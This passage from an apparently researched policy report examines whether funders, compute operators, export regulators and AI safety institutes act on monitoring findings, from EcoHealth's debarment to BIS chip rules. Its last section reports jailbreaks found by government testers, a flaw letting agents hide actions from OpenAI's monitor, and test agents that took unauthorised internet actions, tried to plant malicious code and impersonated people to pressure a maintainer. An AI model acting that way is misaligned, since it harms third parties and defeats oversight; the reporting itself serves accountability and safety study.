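| 17 January 2025 | HHS excludes EcoHealth for five years |

NIH's own rules required it to follow up on EcoHealth's missing report within 30 days. NIH took almost 22 months to ask for it, and EcoHealth submitted it 11 days later. An early reminder might have brought the experiment to NIH's attention before the pandemic, while the Wuhan institute was still cooperating with EcoHealth.

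How long NIH and HHS took to act depends on what counts as detection. In completed months, the intervals were:

| Starting point | Until suspension from federal funding | Until exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The report became overdue | 4 years 7 months | 5 years 3 months |
| NIH noted that it was late | 2 years 9 months | 3 years 5 months |
| NIH wrote about the experiment | 2 years 6 months | 3 years 2 months |
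| HHS OIG published its audit | 1 year 3 months | 1 year 11 months |

October 2021 is probably the fairest starting point, since NIH could not have known about the experiment before it received the report. NIH took milder measures after that, including imposing the special conditions and ending the Wuhan institute's funding, but a measure that affected all of EcoHealth's federal money took two and a half years.

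NIH's most drastic early step, terminating EcoHealth's grant in April 2020, failed because the agency did not follow the rules. It gave "convenience" as the reason, which the regulations did not allow, and it did not give EcoHealth a chance to object or tell it about its right to appeal. EcoHealth's lawyers appealed, and NIH withdrew the termination after 75 days. NIH also acted inconsistently by awarding EcoHealth two new grants in June and September 2020, although it had tried to terminate the old one in April and suspended it in July.

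NIH renewed the grant in April 2023, only three months after the audit. Science's *NIH restarts bat virus grant suspended 3 years ago* reports that the new version paid $576,000 a year for four years and no longer included work on hybrid coronaviruses. The renewal may have been consistent with the audit, because HHS OIG had not recommended excluding EcoHealth. It had asked NIH to make sure that future grants to EcoHealth dealt with the problems it had found, and to consider referring the Wuhan institute for exclusion. HHS excluded the Wuhan institute for ten years in September 2023, less than eight months after the audit. The institute had not responded to the charges, whereas EcoHealth contested its own exclusion for eight months.

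### Why HHS finally excluded EcoHealth

The House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025) attributes the debarment to evidence that a House subcommittee uncovered. The timing gives this some support. The subcommittee published a report on EcoHealth and questioned its president, Peter Daszak, at a hearing on 1 May 2024, and HHS suspended the charity two weeks later.

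But the evidence HHS cited was mostly old. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2024), which announced the suspension, lists 30 items or sets of documents, 28 of which date from September 2023 or earlier. It does not list the subcommittee's report. The main new item was NIH's analysis of computer logs it had held all along. EcoHealth had blamed its late report on being locked out of NIH's reporting system, but the logs showed that it never was. Congress may therefore have supplied the pressure to act, but the government already had most of the evidence. NIH did not formally recommend considering EcoHealth for exclusion until October 2024, five months after HHS suspended it.

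EcoHealth disputed the central finding. It argued that it had already described the same experiment in its report for the previous year, so NIH knew about it. NIH's experts thought it more likely that the two reports described different experiments, and HHS OIG agreed with NIH that an annual report is not immediate notification. However, HHS OIG did not assess the science, and it found that NIH had never clearly defined how or when EcoHealth should give notice. NIH also said it did not believe either experiment was associated with the virus that causes COVID-19.

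The audit's smallest finding, $89,171 in costs that the rules did not allow, was the easiest to resolve. It amounted to about 1% of the roughly $8 million in grants that HHS OIG examined, and EcoHealth said it had repaid all of it. The most important question, whether the virus had passed the growth limit, remained unanswered because nobody obtained the notebooks. EcoHealth's contract with the Wuhan institute had left out a required clause on access to records. An overseer of an AI developer could have the same problem if a partner company holds the logs the overseer needs.

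EcoHealth made larger changes only when exclusion was close. It dismissed Daszak on 6 January 2025 and told HHS that it had appointed interim leaders and an independent monitor. The deciding official concluded that these changes "came too late" to be convincing and that there had not been enough time to assess whether they worked. HHS's *Notice of Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025) bars the charity from receiving federal awards through 14 May 2029. Exclusion protects the government's money during that time, but the official did not confirm that EcoHealth had corrected the problems.

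The EcoHealth case is unusual because few grants draw the attention of a president and two congressional inquiries. An ordinary recipient with a late report and missing records might face no sanction, or might settle the matter quickly without publicity. The timeline of this one case shows where the process can stall, but not how long it typically takes.

### Missing results from clinical trials

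A missing trial result is much easier to detect than a dangerous experiment. Researchers who run certain NIH-funded clinical trials must submit their results to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website, by a deadline. An overseer only has to compare the deadline with the submission date, as the HHS inspector general did in *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Ensure That All Clinical Trial* (2022).

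HHS OIG reviewed all 72 NIH-funded trials whose results were due in 2019 or 2020. Endpoints News' *HHS inspector general* gives the counts:

| Outcome | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results submitted on time | 35 | 49% |
| Results submitted late | 12 | 17% |
| Results never submitted | 25 | 35% |

HHS OIG reviewed every trial due in those two years, so sampling error cannot explain the result, though other years may have been better or worse. NIH ran some of the 72 trials itself, so it was directly responsible for some of the failures.

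NIH should have been able to detect nearly every missing result, because it already had the dates it needed. It also had an obvious way to put pressure on outside researchers, many of whom depend on it for their next grant. Yet HHS OIG found that NIH lacked adequate procedures for making sure that results were submitted, took limited enforcement action, and kept funding new research by those who had not submitted theirs. Better detection alone would therefore have achieved little.

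A remedy would also have been easy to verify, because anyone can check the website for results. The 12 late submissions count as remedies in that sense, but the researchers may have submitted them without pressure from NIH.

A similar rule could work for AI grants. If a grant required a laboratory to publish a safety evaluation by a fixed date, the funder could detect a breach without technical skill. The NIH audit suggests that the funder should also decide in advance what happens if the laboratory misses the deadline, for example by making the next payment depend on publication. However, the rule would check only that an evaluation existed, so a laboratory could comply with a poor one.

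### Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board

Some private funders have tried to gain influence from inside an AI organisation. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017), an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $30 million ($10 million a year for three years) to OpenAI, then a non-profit research organisation. The grant was for general support, so OpenAI could choose how to spend it. Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy, says that as part of the arrangement Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work jointly with one other director.

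A board seat can give a funder information that grant reports rarely contain. A director can question managers and object before a decision is final. Karnofsky could also vote, which an auditor or grant officer cannot do. The seat was arguably more useful than a list of grant conditions to a funder worried about risks that nobody had yet written rules for.

The seat did not give Open Philanthropy control. In early 2018 OpenAI listed four directors: Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Karnofsky and Sam Altman. Under ordinary majority voting, Karnofsky would have needed two of the other three to vote with him to pass anything. A director also has a legal duty to act in the organisation's interests, even when its funder wants something else. Boards usually keep their discussions private, so a director who finds a problem cannot normally publish it as an inspector general would.

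Open Philanthropy's financial influence was also temporary, because after the last payment it had no more of this grant to withhold. In the announcement that listed its directors, OpenAI also said it was broadening its base of funders so that it could invest more in staff and computing power. The more money it raised elsewhere, the less it would have lost by disappointing Open Philanthropy. State supervision of OpenAI's charitable assets, by contrast, does not end when a grant runs out.

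Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board for only a few years. He may have persuaded OpenAI to spend more time on safety, but outsiders cannot tell what the board would have done without him, so it is hard to judge whether the arrangement succeeded. A funder could make a similar seat easier to judge by agreeing with the developer, before paying, on a few safety commitments and that both would report publicly on whether they were met.

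### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is a research charity and does not train frontier models. It depends heavily on public money from UK Research and Innovation, the government's research funder. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to the institute's chair asking it to concentrate on defence and national security. He suggested that this might need different leaders and raised the possibility of reviewing the institute's long-term funding.

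In August, staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They criticised the institute's leadership and its use of public money, and warned that it could collapse if it lost government funding. The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced in September that she would step down.

The institute's leadership began to change about two months after Kyle's letter, far sooner than EcoHealth's did after NIH first complained. The threat to the institute's funding is a likely reason, though staff had been unhappy with the leadership for some time and might have forced a change anyway.

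In his letter, Kyle mainly asked the institute to change its priorities, while the staff alleged faults in how it was run. A move towards defence research would therefore satisfy Kyle without showing that anyone had corrected a fault. A new chief executive might correct the faults the staff alleged, but the Charity Commission or another outside body would have to check. By the end of September 2025, the commission had not announced any findings on the complaint.

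The case also shows a risk in relying on funders as overseers. A government that can redirect a research institute by threatening its budget can do so for good or bad reasons, and staff may hesitate to report problems if that could put the budget at risk. The institute's staff complained despite fearing for its funding, but others might not.

### What private funders leave unpublished

Outsiders know about NIH's late decisions because an inspector general can examine its files and publishes the results. No comparable official routinely checks whether a private foundation acts on its own findings, so the public mostly learns what the foundation chooses to publish. Open Philanthropy said it wrote about its OpenAI grant largely because of the grant's size and unusual structure. It also let OpenAI's staff review the page before publication. This kind of review can correct errors but can also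 make a funder less willing to write frankly about a recipient's weaknesses.

Foundations have understandable reasons to keep failures private. Publicising a failure could make it harder for a small organisation to raise money elsewhere, even after it had fixed the problem. It could also embarrass the staff who chose the grant or start a dispute over whether the criticism was fair. A foundation's simplest sanction is not to renew a grant. This requires no public explanation, so outsiders cannot tell it apart from a change in the foundation's priorities or the end of a project.

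This makes any estimate from published cases unreliable. Suppose a foundation finds serious problems at 20 of the organisations it funds. It stops paying 6, gets verified fixes from 4 and does nothing about the other 10. If it publishes only two cases, both ones where it stopped payment, a reader would conclude that it always acts. In fact it acted in 50% of cases and got a verified fix in only 20%. Conversely, a foundation that published nothing and quietly declined to renew all 20 grants would look inactive although it had acted every time.

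We can't infer from the federal figures how private foundations act on monitoring findings. A private foundation makes fewer grants than NIH and can refuse a recipient a new grant without allowing an appeal, so it may act faster. But it may also act less often, because it has no legal deadline for responding to a problem and no inspector general to notice when it fails to respond. Nobody currently knows which effect is larger for funders of AI work.

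Foundations could help outsiders estimate how often they act on monitoring findings without naming any grantees. Each year, a funder could publish how many grants it reviewed, how many serious problems it found, how it responded, and how many fixes were checked. Because there are so few large AI organisations, readers might still guess which ones had problems, so several foundations might need to combine their figures.

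## Do bodies that control computing power cut it off when rules are broken?

Several operators of public supercomputers publish exact rules for taking computing time away from users, whereas foundations seldom publish what they do about a recipient's failings. The operators regularly take back time that researchers leave unused. Compute authorities also include the agencies that license exports of advanced chips, the most important of which is the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS has fined and blacklisted companies that broke its rules, but it does so to protect national security, not to make AI development safer.

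### Taking back unused time

The US Department of Energy allocates time on some of the world's fastest computers through two main programmes. INCITE assigns up to 60% of the time at the Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories, and ALCC assigns 30%. The INCITE (2024) policies let the laboratories give a project's time to other researchers if the project is using far too little of it, after senior managers have talked to the project's leader.

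INCITE and ALCC both set dates and thresholds for cutting projects' allocations. ALCF's *Pullback Policy*, from Argonne's computing centre, lists the maximum cuts for INCITE projects there. ASCR's *Allocation Reduction Information*, from the Energy Department office behind ALCC, lists fixed reductions for the 2026 allocation year.

| Programme and date | Share of allocation used | Share of unused time removed |
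|---|---|---|
| INCITE at Argonne, 1 May | 10% to 15% | Up to 15% |
| | Under 10% | Up to 30% |
| INCITE at Argonne, 1 September | 33% to 50% | Up to 33% |
| | 10% to 33% | Up to 50% |
| | Under 10% | Up to 75% |
| ALCC, 1 November 2026 | 10% to 25% | 15% |
| | Under 10% | 25% |
| ALCC, 1 March 2027 | 25% to 50% | 25% |
| | Under 25% | 50% |

An ALCC project with 1 million hours that had used 8% of them by 1 November would lose 230,000 of its remaining 920,000 hours. The project's leader receives an email warning two weeks before the cut and can ask for an exemption. Without one, the cut is automatic.

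Projects commonly underuse their computing time. Early in 2024 NERSC (2024), another of the department's computing centres, told its users that more than 20% of projects had used no time. On three dates that year, it planned to take back half of any shortfall against each project's own plan. NERSC's *Allocation Reductions* reports that by 1 October 2024 about 24% of projects had used at least 90% of their initial award, and another 40% were on course to do so by the end of the year. Over a third were not on course, while other projects were running out of computing time.

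Unlike the aid donors Svensson studied, a supercomputer centre has other recipients waiting for any computing time it takes back. INCITE has historically accepted only the top quarter to third of new proposals, and it keeps no time in reserve. But low use is easy to measure and hard to dispute, and a project that wasn't using its time loses little when the centre takes some back. Cuts for low use therefore don't show that a centre would be as firm with a busy user who had broken a rule.

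### Late reports

The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) has stricter rules for late reports than NIH applied to EcoHealth Alliance. Under ALCF's *Quarterly and Year-End Reporting*, if a quarterly report is more than 30 days late, the project's leader and users can no longer submit jobs. Once the report is 90 days late, they lose their accounts.

Argonne restores access within three business days of receiving the report, even if the report is poor. Users can therefore end the penalty themselves, which gives them a strong reason to file. The policy does not show how often Argonne has suspended users. A low suspension rate could mean that a centre is lenient, or that its users file on time because they expect to be suspended if they don't.

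European centres have less leverage to make users submit reports. Users of EuroHPC, a joint supercomputing programme of the EU and other European countries, commit to reporting after their allocation ends, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. *EuroHPC access*, by the Slovenian institute IZUM, which runs one of the machines, gives the deadline as three months after completion. By then the project has no computing time left for the centre to withhold, though the centre could still refuse a later application.

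### Misuse and unsafe work

Operators also restrict what users may do with their computing time. CINECA (2024), an Italian supercomputing centre, limits users to the purposes for which it opened their accounts. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot gives researchers access to computing power, data and AI models. Its projects must finish within 12 months, publish their results openly and report on progress, according to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), which mentions no rule for revoking access. However, ACCESS, a US National Science Foundation programme, also allocates some of the pilot's machines. Under its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), users may do only the work in their approved request, and ACCESS or the machine's operator can suspend or terminate their access.

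Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) has the most explicit terms on AI. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* cover Isambard-AI, AIRR's largest machine. Users must keep to their approved project, comply with the EU's AI Act and any British AI laws where relevant, and supply information the university needs to verify compliance. The university can suspend users who seem to be breaking the terms. It can terminate access for a material breach, or if someone's use of the machine poses a security risk to "any third party". The security ground might cover a project building a model for cyberattacks, even if the project had described its work honestly.

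Lloyd (2026), a minister, was asked in parliament how the government would stop AIRR users infringing copyright. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of 27 April, Lloyd replied that the host university could respond to a breach by investigating, suspending or ending access, withdrawing the allocation or using its rights under the contract. Reasonable suspicion would be enough for it to act. Lloyd gave no example of a university having done any of this.

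The published policies of INCITE, ALCF, ASCR, NERSC, ACCESS, the University of Bristol and Britain's research funder, UKRI, don't mention any case of access being withdrawn for misuse or unsafe AI work. An operator could have suspended a user for misuse without mentioning it in a policy document. INCITE does report declining some renewals, often because a project had made too little progress or had changed so much that it no longer met the criteria. The operators give precise rules and some figures for low use, but only general powers for misuse.

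Part of the reason may be that misuse is harder to detect. Alam (2026) describes an AIRR portal through which allocators can track usage and request reports and audits at any time. Usage records show how many hours a project has used but not whether its model is dangerous, so a team that trained a dangerous model quickly and filed every report on time would appear to be using its allocation well.

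Releasing computing time in stages would suit safety rules well. For an earlier AIRR scheme, UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* set out a trial month for new users, who would receive the full award only after proving that their plans were feasible. An operator could likewise withhold hours until a project passed a safety test. The project would still need those hours, and the operator would not have to prove a breach.

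Users can also lose access without doing anything wrong. The *AI open access call* (2026), a UK government notice updated in September, lets officials pause a project to make room for high-priority work or urgent national needs. They promise as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling. Britain can therefore interrupt a running project when it has a strong enough reason, but its willingness to do so over safety is untested.

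### Why frontier developers have little to lose

Even a strict operator would have little influence over frontier developers, because public awards are too small to train their models. The largest award in Britain's 2026 open access call was 1.4 million hours on one of Isambard-AI's chips. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. The whole award would then provide:

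1.4 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 operations per second ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations

That is about 2% of SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. Isambard-AI's terms also forbid commercial use. In the United States, Dahan and colleagues list Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that provide resources to the NAIRR pilot. If a dispute arose between the pilot and either company, the pilot's researchers could lose access to that company's models, while the company would lose almost nothing.

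California plans to build a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Under SB 53, a consortium would design it and send the legislature a framework by 1 January 2027, but this part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it. The framework is meant to cover how CalCompute would choose projects. The consortium could include safety conditions and a procedure for suspending users from the start, which would be easier than adding them once researchers depend on the cluster. These conditions would mostly bind universities and small companies.

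### How BIS moves from a check to a penalty

Export controls cover much larger amounts of computing power. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can refuse a licence before a chip leaves the United States and can check on the buyer afterwards. In an end-use check, US officials visit a foreign company to see whether it is a genuine business and is using the goods as promised.

BIS escalates if it cannot carry out a check. Under a policy it announced in October 2022, a foreign government has 60 days to allow a requested check. If it does not, BIS can begin placing the company on its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to buy. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS can begin moving the company to the Entity List, where suppliers need a licence to sell it many or all controlled goods. In December 2022 BIS removed about 25 Chinese companies from the Unverified List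 after completing its checks, and moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Russia had not allowed checks. The threat of a harsher listing probably helped in China, since the Chinese government had previously been slow to permit visits.

A committee of government departments decides on changes to the Entity List. According to a BIS rule, Commerce chairs the committee, and State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury also vote. A majority can add a company, but removing one or changing its entry requires a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list. This weakens the incentive to reform that Harrington's model depends on.

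BIS can also attach conditions to a licence. A rule it issued in January 2026 requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment of certain chips bound for China before it leaves the United States. The Chinese recipient must screen its customers to keep out banned users, and the exporter must list any remote users linked to China, Russia or six other places. An exporter that fails to meet these requirements does not yet have permission to ship, so BIS does not need to recover anything.

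When BIS discovers a breach later, it can fine the company up to roughly $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. It can also issue a denial order, which bars the company from exporting American goods. Criminal cases go to the Justice Department.

Politics can override these steps. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Six weeks later it suspended the change until 9 November 2026. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) explains that China agreed in exchange to suspend new export controls on rare earths. The US government suspended the rule to get that concession, not because BIS had found that the subsidiaries were harmless or that it lacked the staff to pursue them.

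### Seagate's sales to Huawei

One of BIS's largest completed cases concerned hard drives, not AI chips. The United States put the Chinese company Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019 and extended the restrictions in August 2020 to many foreign-made products that relied on American technology. Seagate, an American manufacturer, kept selling drives to Huawei until September 2021, although its two main competitors had stopped. BIS alleged that Seagate had supplied more than 7.4 million drives, worth about $1.1 billion, without a licence.

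BIS sent Seagate a proposed charging letter in August 2022 and announced a settlement on 19 April 2023, two years and eight months after the first disputed sales and about a year and a half after the last. A frontier developer could release several models in that time.

Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over five years, which BIS estimated was more than twice its profit from the sales. The deterrence calculation described earlier implies that a fine of exactly twice the profit deters a company only if it expects at least a 50% chance of having to pay. A company that saw a one-in-five chance of being caught would still have made the sales.

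Besides imposing a financial penalty, the settlement required audits of Seagate's export compliance and included a suspended five-year denial order that would take effect only if Seagate broke the terms. The audits let BIS check the corrective action, and the suspended order gave it a stronger penalty to use if the correction failed. Few other cases in this field or in grant-making combine the two so clearly.

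### Renting chips in other countries

Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips found they could rent time on them in data centres elsewhere. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were suddenly among the top importers of advanced AI chips. An October 2023 BIS rule had barred exports of chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China but did not expressly mention renting.

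BIS addressed the gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Under its main test, as described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. The test also covers access by companies from Macau and the other countries in BIS's group D:5, such as Russia and Iran. Linked data centres that share work count as one.

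The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that the threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is about a seventh of the public supercomputer Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 similar chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low and points out that the Biden administration's abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

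The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre starts renting more than the permitted amount to Chinese customers, its operator needs authorisation even if it had no part in importing the chips. An exporter must ask the data centre who its customers are and who owns them. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the exporter must resolve the doubt before shipping. Much of the monitoring therefore falls to exporters, who lose business when they ask too many questions. They have a conflict of interest similar to that of Gujarat's factory auditors, although they can be penalised for ignoring a warning sign.

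Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence regardless of use, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chips for the United Arab Emirates also need licences, except in transactions among approved companies.

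Data centres that were already renting to Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. As of early December 2026, it was too soon to judge whether BIS would cut off those that missed the deadline.

BIS maintains that renting this computing power to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, years before the rule. In May 2026, it also reminded exporters that Chinese-owned companies need licences wherever they are located, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). Yet WilmerHale quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computational capacity "would not be subject to" the export regulations. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which Congress has not passed. A company charged over rentals in 2024 could cite both the advice and the bill in its defence.

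BIS thus had good reason to fear losing in court. Disagreement within the government may also have delayed the agency. BIS described the new rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign that agencies disagreed. The rule's clearer wording should make future cases easier to bring, but companies may still challenge BIS's authority to make the rule.

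### Smuggling

Some chips reach China illegally despite the licensing system. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The people involved falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going.

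Prosecutions like this one don't indicate how many chips reach China illegally, because they cover only the smugglers investigators caught. A rise in prosecutions in 2027 could mean more smuggling or better enforcement.

### Security and safety

BIS decides who may have computing power largely on the basis of where a company is based and whether its work could help a rival military. A Chinese developer, however careful, can rent 800 H100s in Malaysia only if its supplier has a licence, while even a reckless American developer needs no export licence to fill a data centre in Texas. The US government can also apply export controls to AI models, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026, but BIS's record on chips gives little evidence of how it would treat a developer whose models had failed safety tests.

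Much of the export-control system would also be useful for restricting unsafe AI developers. An overseer would need to know which data centres a developer used, how much computing power it rented and whether it was renting more through an intermediary. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires exporters to collect this kind of information about Chinese customers abroad. A safety regulator would need similar records for domestic customers, and a law that made unsafe development grounds for refusing them computing power.

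## Are problems found by government and independent testers fixed?

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) are government institutes that test frontier models only by agreement with developers, so they cannot order a fix or, unlike the EU's AI Office, demand access to a model. They also have nothing to withhold, whereas an export-control agency can withhold chips from a company that breaks its rules. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the work is meant to inform governments about AI's risks and help developers strengthen their systems.

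CAISI started as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its first evaluation, done jointly with Britain's AISI and published in November 2024, covered a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the testers got the model to give "answers that should have been prevented". AISI reported at the end of 2025 that the British government's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere all include commitments to work with the institute, but a company can keep such a commitment without fixing everything the institute finds.

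### Repairs in 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of weaknesses the two institutes had found in their systems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the fastest repair. In July, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf, and found two security flaws. The testers first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then found they could bypass those protections about half the time by also tricking the AI model. An attacker could have taken control of the systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI reported this immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

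AISI worked with OpenAI for longer on a harder problem. From May to August 2025 it looked for ways to get ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to help with biological misuse, and filed more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI says it assessed and prioritised ("triaged") these reports. Some led to changes in the product, policy enforcement or the training of its filters, but OpenAI does not say that every report led to a fix. It does say that AISI judged the safeguards to have become substantially stronger. By the end, an attacker looking for a way past them would probably have triggered enough warnings for OpenAI to ban the account.

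Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives five examples of weaknesses in the filters that screen conversations with its models. Most involved disguising a harmful request so that the filters missed it. Anthropic says it patched some of them. In one case it redesigned its safeguard architecture to address a whole class of attacks. The testers' automated system produced another attack, and Anthropic was still using that attack to improve its safeguards when it published the account. Anthropic gives no repair times, so readers can't compare its speed with OpenAI's.

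The evaluator METR (2025) published a rarer kind of evidence, a count of how many of its recommendations a developer adopted. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, it trained a copy for misuse to see how dangerous the model could become. METR reviewed OpenAI's methods and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported that it had adopted 9, but the adopted items in METR's own table add up to 8.

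| METR's recommendations | Made | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| Other | 11 | 3 (27%) |
| All | 17 | 8 (47%) |

The difference of one may come from the sixth urgent recommendation, which METR counted as only partly addressed. METR had asked for clear criteria for deciding when a model's capability is "high". OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds for biological and chemical risks, but it did not share them.

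Even 47% may be higher than usual, because OpenAI had asked only for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. But almost all the recommendations concerned how to test the model, so rejecting one did not necessarily leave a fault in the product.

### Why every system remained vulnerable

In December 2025 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the government works with developers to find vulnerabilities and "fix them before they are widely used", according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds*. Narayan was commenting on AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in which the institute reported finding a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. A universal jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer a wide range of harmful requests that it should refuse.

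The minister and the institute can both be right, because fixing the weaknesses that testers report does not remove the ones they haven't found. Suppose a system has three weaknesses, which an expert would need 10 minutes, 2 hours and 7 hours to find. Testers report the first two and the developer fixes both. The next tester will still find the system vulnerable, but the quickest attack now takes 7 hours instead of 10 minutes.

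AISI measured a similar difference between two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first, using a publicly known weakness, and more than 7 hours to break the second, which required a new attack. AISI doesn't identify the systems, and they may come from different developers, so the comparison doesn't show that any one company made its models 40 times harder to break.

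Progress was also uneven. Several developers had put most of their effort into preventing biological misuse, and AISI often found it much easier to get their models to help with other harmful requests. Some recent systems were broken by basic, widely available attacks. More capable models were not noticeably harder to break. In one set of tests, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI concluded that protection depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into it.

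Users download open-weight models and run them on their own machines, so a problem found after release may be impossible to fix. The developer cannot patch those copies, and users can cheaply remove the safeguards. Testers' findings are therefore most useful before the developer publishes the model.

### Checking the repairs

Outside testers often can't check a developer's fixes. In spring 2026 AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had addressed the problem, and that outside testing organised by OpenAI confirmed that the final version blocked all verified serious cyber jailbreaks. But AISI could not properly test the final version before OpenAI released it publicly.

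From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents inside the company and found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that by 22 October OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its safeguards in actual use. METR and Redwood had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information.

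If six hours of work was enough to find the flaw in GPT-5.5, a retest of similar length would not have delayed the release by much. It could have shown whether the original attack still worked, although it could not have proved the model safe, because a harder attack might still have succeeded. A developer could make such retests routine by giving the tester the final version a few days before release.

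### When the tester causes the problem

Outside testers can also cause problems. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes how AI agents tried to attack real people and organisations during one of its cybersecurity tests. AISI had run a hacking challenge in a simulated network 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet.

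| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These percentages are a poor guide to how often the models would misbehave elsewhere. Most of the actions came from a single agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI had also given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and posed as several invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

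AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI had no system to watch the agents as they worked, so detection came from its security team, which noticed unusual internet traffic. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models became more capable. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the task.

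AISI said it was tightening controls on internet access, introducing real-time monitoring that can block an agent's actions, and checking that agents can solve each task in the intended way. It also began auditing past tests for similar behaviour and planned an independent review by METR. On 1 October AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Three weeks later it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack. AISI had therefore taken some corrective action within about two months.

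The developers had their own problems to fix, since their models had deceived people without being told to. Anthropic planned to check the records of AISI's tests for signs of misaligned behaviour. It was already investigating four incidents in which a different testing partner had mistakenly connected Anthropic's models to the internet. OpenAI disclosed a similar case, in which its models broke into a real website during a test by the security firm Irregular. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* cites a source who said that the companies involved had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards. A written agreement on who controls and monitors the internet connection would be an inexpensive way to prevent some of these failures.

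### Assessors inside the companies

Until late 2026, developers often had final approval over what testers published. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic gave up some of this control on 15 October, when it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk teams.

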